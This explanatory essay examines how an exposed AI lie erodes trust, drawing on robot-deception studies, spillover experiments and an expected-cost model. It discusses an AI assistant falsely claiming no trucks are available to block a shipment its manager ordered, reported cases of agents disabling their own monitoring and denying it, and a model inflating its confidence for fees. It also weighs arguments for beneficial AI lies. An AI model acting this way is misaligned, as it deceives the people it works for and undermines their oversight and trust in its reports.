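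People can also accept a lie from a machine if they think it has a good enough reason. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to read one of three short stories about a robot:

- A robot carer looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and keeps forgetting that her husband died three years ago. When she asks when he will be home, the robot tells her that he will be home soon.
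- A robot in a home goods store complains of soreness while it helps to carry a couch, although it can't feel anything. A worried colleague asks another worker to take its place.
- A robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest while it cleans.

About 165 people read each story. The table shows their average ratings and how many offered one of the common justifications or wrote that the behaviour could not be justified.

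| Robot's behaviour | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Offered a common justification | Called it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to the patient | +22.7 | 62.4 | 98 | 10 |
| Pretended to feel sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 45 | 38 |
| Filmed secretly | −74.6 | 78.3 | 38 | 58 |

Participants found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned soreness, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the feigned soreness, so their approval depended on more than how deceptive the robot seemed. Of the 98 people who gave a common justification for the lie, 64 said that it prevented harm and 34 that it spared Maria's feelings. Nearly all the common justifications for the feigned soreness were that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues. Most people who defended the filming mentioned robberies in the area, and the rest thought the owner might be checking the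 quality of the cleaning.

The filming was also the only case in which most people blamed someone besides the robot. Of the 161 people who read that story, 111 said the owner or manager of the property had been deceptive too. In the other two stories, about three-quarters of readers named only the robot.

The three stories differ in more than the type of deception. The robot lied for the patient's sake, while the hidden camera served the owner, so the gap in approval may reflect who benefited. Opinions about the lie to Maria also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, and only 110 readers made clear that they were rating the lie. Some of the others may have approved of the robot's care in general.

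### Approval is not trust

Rosero and colleagues didn't ask whether people would trust the robot afterwards. Maria is unlikely to lose trust in it, because she probably won't find out about the lie or remember it. Her daughter might approve of the lie and still wonder whether to believe the robot when it tells her that Maria slept well and ate her lunch, since a robot that lies to spare people pain has a reason to lie to her too.

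The Rely-or-Verify results and a simulated emergency drive by Rogers, Webber and Howard at Georgia Tech both suggest that the daughter's doubt would be a common reaction. In the simulated drive, trust did not fully recover even though the robot had lied to keep the driver safe. But no group in that study heard a selfish lie, so a good motive could still have reduced the loss of trust.

In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024), Rosero says that experiments with real or simulated robots are likely to show more clearly than written stories how people see deception by robots. The most useful addition to these experiments would be a later message from the same robot that participants could either accept or pay to check.

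### Lying to one person to protect another

The question is harder when an AI system deceives the people it works for in order to prevent grave harm to others. Suppose an AI assistant at a food company concludes from a test that a batch of baby formula is contaminated. The manager thinks the result was a false alarm and orders the batch shipped. The assistant falsely reports that no trucks are available, and the manager later discovers the lie in a log.

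The manager was the person deceived but not the person helped, so the manager doesn't fit any of the groups in these experiments. In the studies by Levine and Schweitzer, a lie either helped the listener or cost the listener money and enriched the liar. The assistant's lie cost the manager money, but the assistant gained nothing from it. Maria's case also differs from the manager's, because the robot deceived her to protect her.

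The manager may also deny that there was any harm to prevent. If the company destroys the batch without more tests, nobody will know who was right. The participants in the coin games could not disagree about this, because the researchers had told them exactly what each message would pay. The three objections to paternalistic lies would probably be stronger here. The manager could doubt the assistant's motive, resent losing control of the decision, and believe that the assistant's judgment was wrong.

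Parents who bought the formula might react very differently. Levine and Schweitzer cite research on crime rings, whose members deceive outsiders but trust one another because they look after each other. The same lie could therefore make the assistant seem more trustworthy to the people it protects and less trustworthy to the people it works for.

### Does the motive soften the loss?

A lie told for a good reason would arguably lose less trust, even with the manager. In the trust games in the table, how willing people were to pass money depended on whether their partner had helped or harmed someone, and hardly at all on whether the partner had lied. People also forgave the carer robot for a statement that most of them considered deceptive. If the manager came to accept that the batch was dangerous, the lie might look more like an act of conscience than a sign of bad character.

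The diagnosticity account supports the same conclusion. If the manager thinks that even a very honest assistant would lie to stop babies being poisoned, the lie is weak evidence of general dishonesty.

But the manager also has to decide whether to believe the assistant's next report, and a good motive may not help much with that. In Rely-or-Verify, people relied on an honest partner 20 percentage points more often than on one who had told only helpful lies. The manager now has to guess when the assistant will think a lie is justified, which depends on its beliefs about the facts as well as its values. Asking it directly doesn't help, because an assistant that would lie to stop a shipment would have the same reason to deny that it was lying.

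As in the game, it is worth relying on a report only if the chance that it is false is below

cost of checking ÷ loss from acting on a false report

In Rely-or-Verify, this limit is $0.50 ÷ $1.50, or one-third. Suppose that checking a report costs the manager $100 and acting on a false one costs $10,000, so the limit is 1 per cent. The assistant writes 1,000 reports a year, and the manager expects one of them to contain a protective lie. If every report is equally likely to contain it, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, and the manager can reasonably rely on them all. But if the lie must be in one of the 20 reports on product safety, each of those has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the manager should check all 20.

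A manager who knew the assistant's good motive for lying could tell which subjects it might lie about, and so could still use most of its reports. The manager would be unable to rely on its reports about safety, though, where they most need accurate information. If the manager wasn't sure of the motive, they might doubt all the other reports too.

The assistant could also have openly refused to arrange the shipment and said why. That would not have damaged its credibility, though the manager could then have found another way to ship the batch. In the firefighting game described earlier, trust fell when a robot declined to help, but ended higher if the robot had explained its reason. Nobody appears to have compared an open refusal with a protective lie that prevents the same harm.

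## Does one AI's lie lower trust in other AIs?

People judge AI systems in general by the misconduct of one. In the main experiment on this, people who read about an AI assistant that sabotaged its colleagues' work thought worse of all AIs, while the same story about a human assistant hardly changed what people thought of humans. But the offence was sabotage rather than a lie, and participants gave moral judgments rather than ratings of trust. Real cases are harder to interpret, partly because people keep using systems they don't trust.

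### How far could the damage spread?

A user who catches a chatbot in a lie could distrust only the rest of that conversation. Their distrust could also extend to every copy of the same model, everything the company makes, or AI in general.

People's opinions of a single AI system partly carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task and differed between tasks. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although skill at grammar is a poor guide to skill at planning trips.

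*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that their trust depended on the task rather than the agent. They seemed to withdraw trust mainly for actions they couldn't undo and that other people would see. This is compatible with the first study, in which about two-thirds of the difference did not carry over.

Both studies concern how well a system performs. Distrust after a lie might carry over to other AIs more than distrust after poor performance, because dishonesty is less tied to a particular subject than skill is.

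### Judging a group by one member

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one assistant's misconduct damages the reputation of others, which they call moral spillover. In their first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. The software disrupted coworkers' work, and many employees were scolded for poor performance. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

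Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also answered the same questions about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general.

The second study, with 684 participants, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how much the sabotage raised ratings, on a seven-point scale, of the tendency to act immorally, compared with the harmless story.

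| Study | Assistant | Rise for the assistant | Group | Rise for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 |
| 1 | Human | 2.63 | Human personal assistants | 0.82 |
| 2 | AI called Ezal | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 |
| 2 | Human called Ezal | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 |

In the first study, the sabotage worsened all three judgments of the group, and the difference between chatbots and humans was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.13 for the tendency to act immorally, 0.06 for the tendency to act morally and 0.02 for moral concern. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By the usual conventions, the effects range from small to nearly large.

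In the second study, the damage spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. The effect sizes for this difference were 0.04 for both the tendency to act morally and the tendency to act immorally, and less than 0.01 for moral concern. The figure for acting morally is doubtful, because the paper reports an identical test statistic for both tendencies and its averages for acting morally imply a much smaller effect. The result for acting immorally is consistent with its averages.

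Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans when one of them does wrong. One AI's wrongdoing did worsen ratings of AIs in general more than one person's did for humans, but AIs started with a better reputation and were still rated as less immoral. After the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general at 3.61 for the tendency to act immorally, while humans in general got 4.05 even after the harmless story.

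The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People may see AIs as outsiders and so as all alike, whereas they know from experience how much humans vary. People may also not yet have settled expectations of AIs. Almost everyone has met dishonest people, so a story about another one adds little to what they know. If the second explanation is right, the same may become true of AIs as people get to know more of them, and the effect may shrink.

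These results are only indirect evidence of how lies affect trust. The assistant's excuse was presumably dishonest, but the sabotage did most of the harm. Someone might also think a chatbot is more likely to do wrong and still trust its arithmetic. The earlier experiment on chatbots with a hidden aim is more relevant because it measured general trust, which fell slightly after a debriefing, but it did not include a dishonest human for comparison.

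Good experiences can spread in the same way. In a review for the Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat describe studies in which friendly contact with one robot improved people's attitudes to all robots. They found no evidence of long-term changes in people's moral concern for AIs. The sabotage experiments also measured attitudes only once, immediately after the story.

### Mistakes spread too

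A larger set of experiments found that people generalise from an algorithm's mistakes more than from a person's. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services. In the first, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

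The explanation again seems to be that people think algorithms are alike. In another study, participants rated how similar algorithms doing this kind of work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for the difference in expected failures.

Longoni and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some participants that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who weren't told. They no longer thought an algorithm significantly more likely to fail than a person. In another study, the difference also disappeared when a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

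People with technical knowledge overgeneralised too. The effect appeared among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and technology, and in another study it was no weaker among people who scored well on a test about AI and algorithms.

None of these studies included a group that read about no failure, which is a significant weakness. They show that people expected the second algorithm to fail more often than the second person, but not how much the first failure raised either expectation. The study about contractors is the most convincing because everyone in the relevant comparison read about the same mistake by an algorithm.

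One of the studies measured trust by having participants read about a Pennsylvania police department's failure in monitoring child abuse, then rate how much they would trust another department, in Rhode Island. The average rating was 2.52 out of 7 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both used a person. Some of this gap may come from a reluctance to let an algorithm monitor child abuse at all.

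In another study, after an algorithm, person or brand failed, participants rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They attributed the brand's failure to people rather than algorithms. A chatbot's lie may therefore lower trust in its company's competitors if users see the lie as something AI does, but may not if they see it as something the company did.

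In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use the others. These were failures of competence, like those in the government studies, so it remains unclear whether distrust would spread further after a lie than after a mistake.

### When is it reasonable to generalise?

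Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. If one copy lies, another copy in the same situation would probably lie too. People are not copies of each other in this way, so a dishonest accountant's colleague has a different character even if they trained at the same firm.

The earlier worked example can be extended to show how much a lie should change a user's opinion of other systems. Suppose the user is 90 per cent sure that each system is honest. One of them lies, and the user's confidence in it falls to 15 per cent. Let s be the chance that another system is honest only if the first one is, because they share whatever makes a system honest or dishonest. If they don't share it, the user learns nothing about the other system and stays 90 per cent sure. Confidence in the other system should then be

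s × 15 + (1 − s) × 90

The values of s in the table are invented.

| Other system | Chance that it shares the cause (s) | Confidence in its honesty after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the same model | 95% | 19% |
| Another model from the same company | 50% | 53% |
| A model from another company | 10% | 83% |

Given these numbers, it is sensible to distrust all copies of the model but a mistake to distrust every AI system equally, because that treats every system as a copy of the one that lied.

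People can also go too far in generalising from one copy of a model to another. The same model behaves differently under different instructions, so if a shop had told its chatbot to exaggerate discounts, the lie would be better evidence about the shop than about the model. Another copy of that model, helping students with their essays, might be honest. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, one copy of GPT-4o misled participants and another, with new instructions, corrected the falsehoods.

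If an AI's instructions caused the lie, the damage should mostly stay within conversations that use those instructions. If the lie came from training, starting a new conversation won't help.

Some distrust of AI in general may be justified too. Companies train their models in similar ways, so if a common method made one model dishonest, it may have had the same effect on others. A user who assumed that AI systems could not lie would also have good reason to revise that view after one proven lie. That lie is a reason to check whether other systems are honest, but it does not show that they all lie.

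A company that says its own model is different needs to show that it doesn't share the cause. The information about contractors worked in the experiment because participants had no reason to doubt it. They might be less willing to believe a company that is trying to sell its model.

### False statements that companies have disclosed

AI companies now publish cases in which their own systems made false statements. OpenAI used to report misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, mainly in research publications such as system cards. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", but that this had changed during the year because it had begun to see new kinds of real-world effects. Anthropic had already published its account of the misreported tool result.

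In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet for its agents' behaviour, and that they might have been "benign" but too persistent in pursuing their tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

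Some press coverage moved quickly from one company's agents to AI in general. The headline of Collins (2026), *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, continued with "AI agents lying about their behavior should concern everyone". The summary line of Rao (2026), *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, was about weak safeguards on "AI systems". Neither wording is necessarily wrong, since other companies' agents could have the same problem. But readers who already think AI systems are all alike may take a report about one company as proof about every company.

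### Why growing use doesn't show that trust is intact

Use of AI kept growing as companies disclosed these cases, but that growth may not mean that the public was unconcerned. At the time of the October disclosure, ABC News was also reporting a poll, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which most Americans said that AI was bad for society.

The poll doesn't show that false statements by AI agents reduced trust. People may think AI is bad for society because of its effects on jobs, electricity use or schools, even if they find a particular chatbot honest. To measure the effect of a disclosure, a pollster would have to ask similar people about AI honesty before and after the disclosure, and compare those who had heard about it with those who hadn't.

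Growing use does not show that trust survived, because the total number of users can rise while people who learn about a lie leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. A tenth of them hear about a lie, and a fifth of those stop using the chatbot, so it loses 2 million users. If 15 million other people start using it in the same period, its total still rises by 13 per cent.

People who stay may also use the chatbot differently, which a count of weekly users would not show. They might stop asking it about their health but still let it tidy up their emails, or they might start checking answers they used to accept. Most of the ChatGPT users Zhan and colleagues interviewed had cut back selectively like this.

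Others stay because they have no good alternative, like the students who relied on AI late at night despite their low opinion of its accuracy. An employee whose company has built its work around a chatbot may have even less choice. AI systems are also becoming more useful, which gives people a reason to use them more even if they trust them less. To tell whether disclosures of false statements slowed the growth in use, we would need to know how fast use would have grown without them.

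Many users may never notice a problem. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes using AI to search millions of conversations for misbehaviour. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In some of these conversations, the AI reviewers found problems that users didn't appear to have noticed. Those users had no reason to stop using the system, so we can't infer from their continued use how they would react to discovering a lie.

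### A water company that deceived its regulator

Severn Trent Water, a British utility, is an extreme example of a company whose customers stayed because they had to. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014), in *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation*, followed the company through a scandal. Between 2000 and 2005, Severn Trent gave its regulator, Ofwat, false information about its performance. Ofwat used companies' performance figures to set prices and relied on the companies to report them honestly, because it couldn't afford to audit them itself.

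When an employee reported the manipulation in 2004, the board denied it and put him through a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. It sent Ofwat only an edited summary of its internal investigation. The employee then took his evidence to a newspaper.

A new board took over in February 2005 and did almost the opposite. It cooperated with the authorities, and when its own investigators found that the customer relations department was keeping two sets of performance data, it gave the evidence to Ofwat. The company apologised to its 3.5 million customers and refunded them £10.6 million. In 2008, Ofwat fined it £35.8 million, and a court fined it another £2 million after it pleaded guilty. By August 2008, almost four years after the story broke, its chief executive had told staff that the affair was over. The next year, the company won an industry award for utility of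 the year.

Customers couldn't switch to another supplier, so the company would have kept them however little they trusted it. It announced a 30 per cent rise in profit in the same week in 2006 that it offered compensation. Sales and profit therefore wouldn't have shown whether the scandal had damaged trust.

The evidence that trust recovered is better than that, but little of it concerns customers. Gillespie and colleagues interviewed five senior managers and a union official, and studied press reports, regulators' documents and the company's records. The judges of the award included consumer organisations and people from the industry. The managers said employees had mixed reactions to the new ethical culture, with a good deal of cynicism.

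In public, the company blamed its previous management, much as an AI company might blame a model that it has since replaced. But in meetings with staff around the company, the chief executive argued that its culture was the root cause, and that employees who blamed the customer relations team could have done the same thing. The Serious Fraud Office charged the company but no individuals, because it considered the deception a corporate offence.

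Southern Water and Thames Water were also reporting performance data in dubious ways at the time. A customer who suspected other water companies of misleading the regulator because of the Severn Trent scandal would have been right about at least two.

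## What would a single exposed AI lie cost?

Nobody has measured the cost of one exposed AI lie, but we can work out what it depends on. People who stop relying on a system lose the benefit of sound advice they would otherwise have followed. With the invented inputs below, that loss is between $5 million and $37 million a year if a million people learn of the lie. The total depends as much on how long the distrust lasts as on how strong it is, and researchers know much less about how long it lasts.

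The expected cost of a lie is

p × (N × f × V × T + S)

where p is the chance that somebody exposes the lie, N is the number of people who learn of it, and f is the fall in each person's chance of following a piece of sound advice. V is what a year of sound advice is worth to someone who follows all of it, T is how many years the fall lasts, and S is the loss from lower reliance on other AI systems. The formula covers only the damage to trust. Any harm that the lie did to people who believed it comes on top.

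### How much evidence is there for each number?

Any estimate of the chance of exposure is a guess. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants without feedback followed an always-wrong chatbot about half the time, so a user working alone would probably miss many lies. But a model that lies in one conversation would probably lie in similar ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, says that so many people send Claude messages that its decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. Suppose a model tells the same lie in 1,000 conversations, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one conversation exposes the lie is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

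The number of people who learn of the lie depends mostly on press coverage, and is also a guess.

The evidence on how far reliance would fall is all indirect. The high case is 0.37, the estimated long-run gap in the trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues between a partner who had lied twice and one who had been just as selfish without lying. This is only a stand-in, because passing money to a stranger is not the same as following a chatbot's advice. The low case, 0.05, comes from a study in which Smith and colleagues told people about a chatbot's hidden aim. Afterwards, those who had seen no warnings were less willing to act on AI assistants' advice without checking it, by 5 per cent of the rating scale's range. Their plans to act on that particular chatbot's advice fell by 10 per cent of the range. Ratings are not probabilities, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the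 effect.

The exact value of lost reliance is known only in the laboratory. In the trust game, each percentage-point drop in the chance of passing cost the two players a combined $0.12 a round, which adds up to the $4.44 loss described earlier. Nobody has put a comparable dollar value on a chatbot's advice.

How long the loss of trust would last is close to a pure guess. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions and worsened collaboration between people and the AI. When the system was badly calibrated on one type of question, trust fell for that type. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people trusted an AI less on the next task after following its advice backfired, and that this loss of trust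 was associated with worse performance. Both studies concern errors rather than lies, and neither result extends to months or years.

The loss to other AI systems is also uncertain. In the sabotage experiment described in the previous section, one AI's misconduct worsened moral ratings of AIs in general by about two-fifths as much as it worsened ratings of that AI. Nobody has made the same comparison for reliance after a lie.

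### A worked example

Suppose a million people learn of the lie, each considers 100 pieces of sound advice from the system a year, and each piece they follow is worth $1 to them. These numbers are invented, but the two values used here for f, the fall in the chance that a person follows a piece of advice, are not. If f is 0.37, each person misses out on $37 a year, for a total of $37 million. If f is 0.05, the total is $5 million.

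Reliance would probably return gradually. If half of the remaining loss disappears every h years, the total cost is the starting annual cost times h ÷ 0.69. The table shows the total in millions of dollars, first for an exposed lie and then for one with a 10 per cent chance of exposure.

| Time for half the lost reliance to return | Exposed, fall of 0.05 | Exposed, fall of 0.37 | 10% chance, fall of 0.05 | 10% chance, fall of 0.37 |
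|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 13 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 7.2 | 53 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 36 | 267 | 3.6 | 27 |

A small fall in trust that takes five years to halve adds up to a greater loss than a large one that halves in three months. If some of the fall is permanent, the total never stops growing. But the company might replace the model long before five years are up, which would end the loss early if users judged the new model on its own record.

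The lie could also reduce people's reliance on other AI systems. If the same people get equally valuable advice from those systems, and their reliance on them falls two-fifths as much as their reliance on the system that lied, that adds about $15 million a year to the $37 million. Rival companies and their users bear this added cost, so a company that counted only its own lost subscriptions would underestimate the damage.

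### True warnings that nobody believes

Valuing every piece of advice at $1 ignores the rare message that matters far more. Suppose that 1,000 of the million people receive a true warning from the system during the year, such as one about a gas leak, and that ignoring it carries a 1 per cent chance of death. If the chance of heeding it falls by 0.37, 370 more people ignore it and, on average, 3.7 of them die. At $10 million a life, also an invented figure, this costs another $37 million, as much as the loss from all the ordinary advice.

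Studies of whether people stop heeding tornado warnings after many false alarms have produced conflicting results. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal.

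Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People didn't know the share, and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. If this is generally true, it is hard to see how disbelief could explain the extra deaths, though people may not do what they report in a survey when the siren sounds. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, had already called the research on this question "incomplete and inconclusive".

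People may accept false alarms that are honest errors in exchange for early warning, but they have less reason to accept deliberate ones. The driving experiment with a false warning about police didn't test this, because it had no second drive.

### The CIA's fake vaccination campaign

A real deception in Pakistan shows the harm disbelief can do. In 2011 the CIA organised an immunisation campaign as cover for trying to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Guardian exposed the ruse that July. The Pakistani Taliban then accused health workers of spying for the CIA and claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

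*In vaccines we trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist groups. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of support, relative to districts at the 10th. Each standard deviation of extra support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average. The intensity of vaccination drives did not differ systematically between high- and low-support districts, so the fall came mainly from parents' reluctance. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors, most of whom had no connection to the CIA.

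These figures combine the effects of the deception and the propaganda. Vaccination stayed stable where support for Islamist groups was low, which suggests that news of the ruse did little damage unless someone amplified it. Vaccination also fell more among girls than boys, as one would expect if some parents believed the sterilisation rumour. The damage from an AI's lie could similarly depend on who repeats the story and whether their audience already distrusts AI.

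### Old answers and new promises

An exposed lie also casts doubt on what the system said before. If each of the million people rechecks five old answers, and each check takes $1 worth of time, the one-off cost is $5 million, as much as the smaller fall in reliance would cost in a year. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, suggests a test that might reduce this cost. Evaluators would ask a system follow-up questions whenever it said something false, and require that it never lie to hide the mistake. Users could then recheck an old answer by asking the system about it.

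Promises and apologies may recover less of the loss than a company hopes. In the trust game, the two players' estimated long-run loss after two lies fell from $4.44 a round to $3.48 if the liar promised to behave, and to $1.92 if the liar also apologised. Schweitzer and colleagues caution that such differences can reflect small, statistically insignificant changes in how often people passed money. They also suggest, but did not test, that a second violation after trust has returned may do far more harm than the first. If so, a company whose model lied again after an update could lose all the trust its earlier repairs had regained.

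### Why the cost might be small

People may go on relying on a system they no longer trust. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports June polls that found growing use of chatbots, even for health questions, among a public sceptical of AI companies. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew Research poll that found mostly negative views of AI alongside record use. If people have no good alternative, f could be close to zero however angry they are. But growing use for health questions also increases V, because people have more to lose by ignoring a correct answer about their health.

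Many people would forget the story or never learn that the falsehood was deliberate, and a falsehood that could pass for an error damages trust far less than a proven lie.

Checking also limits the loss. In the example, people discard advice they distrust. If they could instead check each piece of advice for 10 cents, they would lose 10 cents rather than a dollar, and the total loss would fall from $37 million to $3.7 million. *Truthful AI* discusses this "trust but verify" policy and accepts that it can work, since confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. But checking is expensive when the data are hard to get, the reasoning is difficult, or there are many statements to check.

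### Is some lost trust a gain?

Trusting the system less could benefit people who trusted it too much to begin with. The earlier studies of wrong advice suggest that many people trust AI too much. For them, the harm of ignoring good advice after a lie has to be weighed against the benefit of ignoring bad advice.

Suppose the system in the example also gives each person five pieces of bad advice a year, and following one costs L dollars. If the lie lowers reliance on good and bad advice equally, each person loses 100 × f dollars and saves 5 × f × L dollars. They gain overall only if L is more than $20, however much reliance falls. Above that threshold, the system's advice does more harm than good on average, so people would gain by ignoring it even if it had never lied. With 25 pieces of bad advice a year, the threshold drops to $4.

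An exposed lie would make trust better calibrated only if it lowered reliance on bad advice more than on good advice. Feedback did something like this in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because it showed people which adviser to ignore. Users who learn of a lie find out that the system is willing to deceive them, but usually not which of its other answers are false. *Truthful AI* points out that people who can't tell an AI's true statements from its false ones can disbelieve the false ones only by also disbelieving some true ones. The doctors studied by Srinivasan and Thomason likewise rejected correct advice more often when their trust was low.

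Scepticism has limits as a defence even against a dishonest system. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that knows whether it is likely to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence to a user. The user can pay a fee to delegate the task, or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. An honest agent reports what it knows, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees over two rounds.

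The researchers gave a language model the strategic role and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They then calculated how this would affect an ideal user who learns from each result. If she took the reports at face value, she would lose 68 per cent of the gains an honest agent would have brought her. If she knew how the agent reported and made the best possible decisions in response, she would still lose about 48 per cent, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

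Too much suspicion also left users worse off. When every agent was strategic but more than 73 per cent were highly able, a user who believed everything did better than a sophisticated user who underestimated the agents.

These percentages measure the loss from habitual distortion, so they shouldn't go into the formula for a single lie. If a system is otherwise honest, its reports are still informative after one lie, and users lose only the information they choose to ignore. This makes the loss easier to reverse, but also means nearly all of it is unnecessary.

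In the model, a reputation for honesty can also protect a liar. A user who is sure that an agent is honest blames a failure on bad luck, so the agent loses nothing by falsely claiming to be confident. The language model didn't fully exploit this. It overestimated how much it would lose if caught. Even where its next fee was guaranteed, it expected on average to get less than half of it, and it bluffed less than the theory predicts for an agent whose fee is safe.

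### What is an AI's credibility worth?

Anthropic argues that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what AI tells them about the world and about itself. Anthropic also says that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people, so a lie that seems ethical in one conversation can badly damage trust in all the later ones. This is one reason Anthropic wants Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless.

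This argument concerns N in the formula. Someone who tells a friend a kind lie risks the trust of that friend and perhaps a few others, while a widely used system that tells one risks the trust of everyone who hears about it. The argument is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic does not estimate the damage. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in people believing what Claude says.

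Credibility matters most for statements that nobody can check. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people dismiss what AI systems say about their own inner states because it comes from an AI, without considering the particular statement. It compares this to the philosopher Fricker's account of prejudice, in which a listener gives someone less credit than they deserve because of who they are. If people already dismiss such statements, an exposed lie would barely reduce how much they rely on them. But it would give people a better reason for their disbelief than they had before, which would make that disbelief harder to change.

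Being believed can also make agreements possible. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note, argues that if companies could make offers that advanced AI systems had reason to believe, both sides might gain from trade instead of coming into conflict. The same should hold when an AI system makes the offer, and people would be unwise to accept an offer from a system they had caught lying.

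However, some researchers argue that a ban on AI lies would rule out some that do more good than harm. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that an AI teammate that models what people believe could manipulate them for the greater good, without malice. They consider the ethics unresolved. According to ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), people in their research were open to such deception, especially by a robot. The article compares it to a doctor softening bad news to keep up a patient's spirits. The Next Web (2021) reports on a Carnegie Mellon preprint that apparently went further, claiming that developing AI that lies is ethical and may even be necessary.

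The formula gives this argument some support when few people would hear of the lie. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, a million people would hear of the lie once it was exposed, and half the lost reliance returns within a year, the expected cost is between $0.7 million and $5.3 million. A lie that saved one life, valued at $10 million, would then be worth telling. But if 100 million people would hear of it, the expected cost rises to between $72 million and $534 million, and the same lie would do more harm than good.

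An AI system that decided in this way when to lie would have to estimate its chance of exposure. It would probably tell similar lies in many conversations, which would raise that chance. If its users found out that it made such calculations, they would have the same reason to doubt it as the manager in the baby formula example, even if nobody had caught it in a lie.
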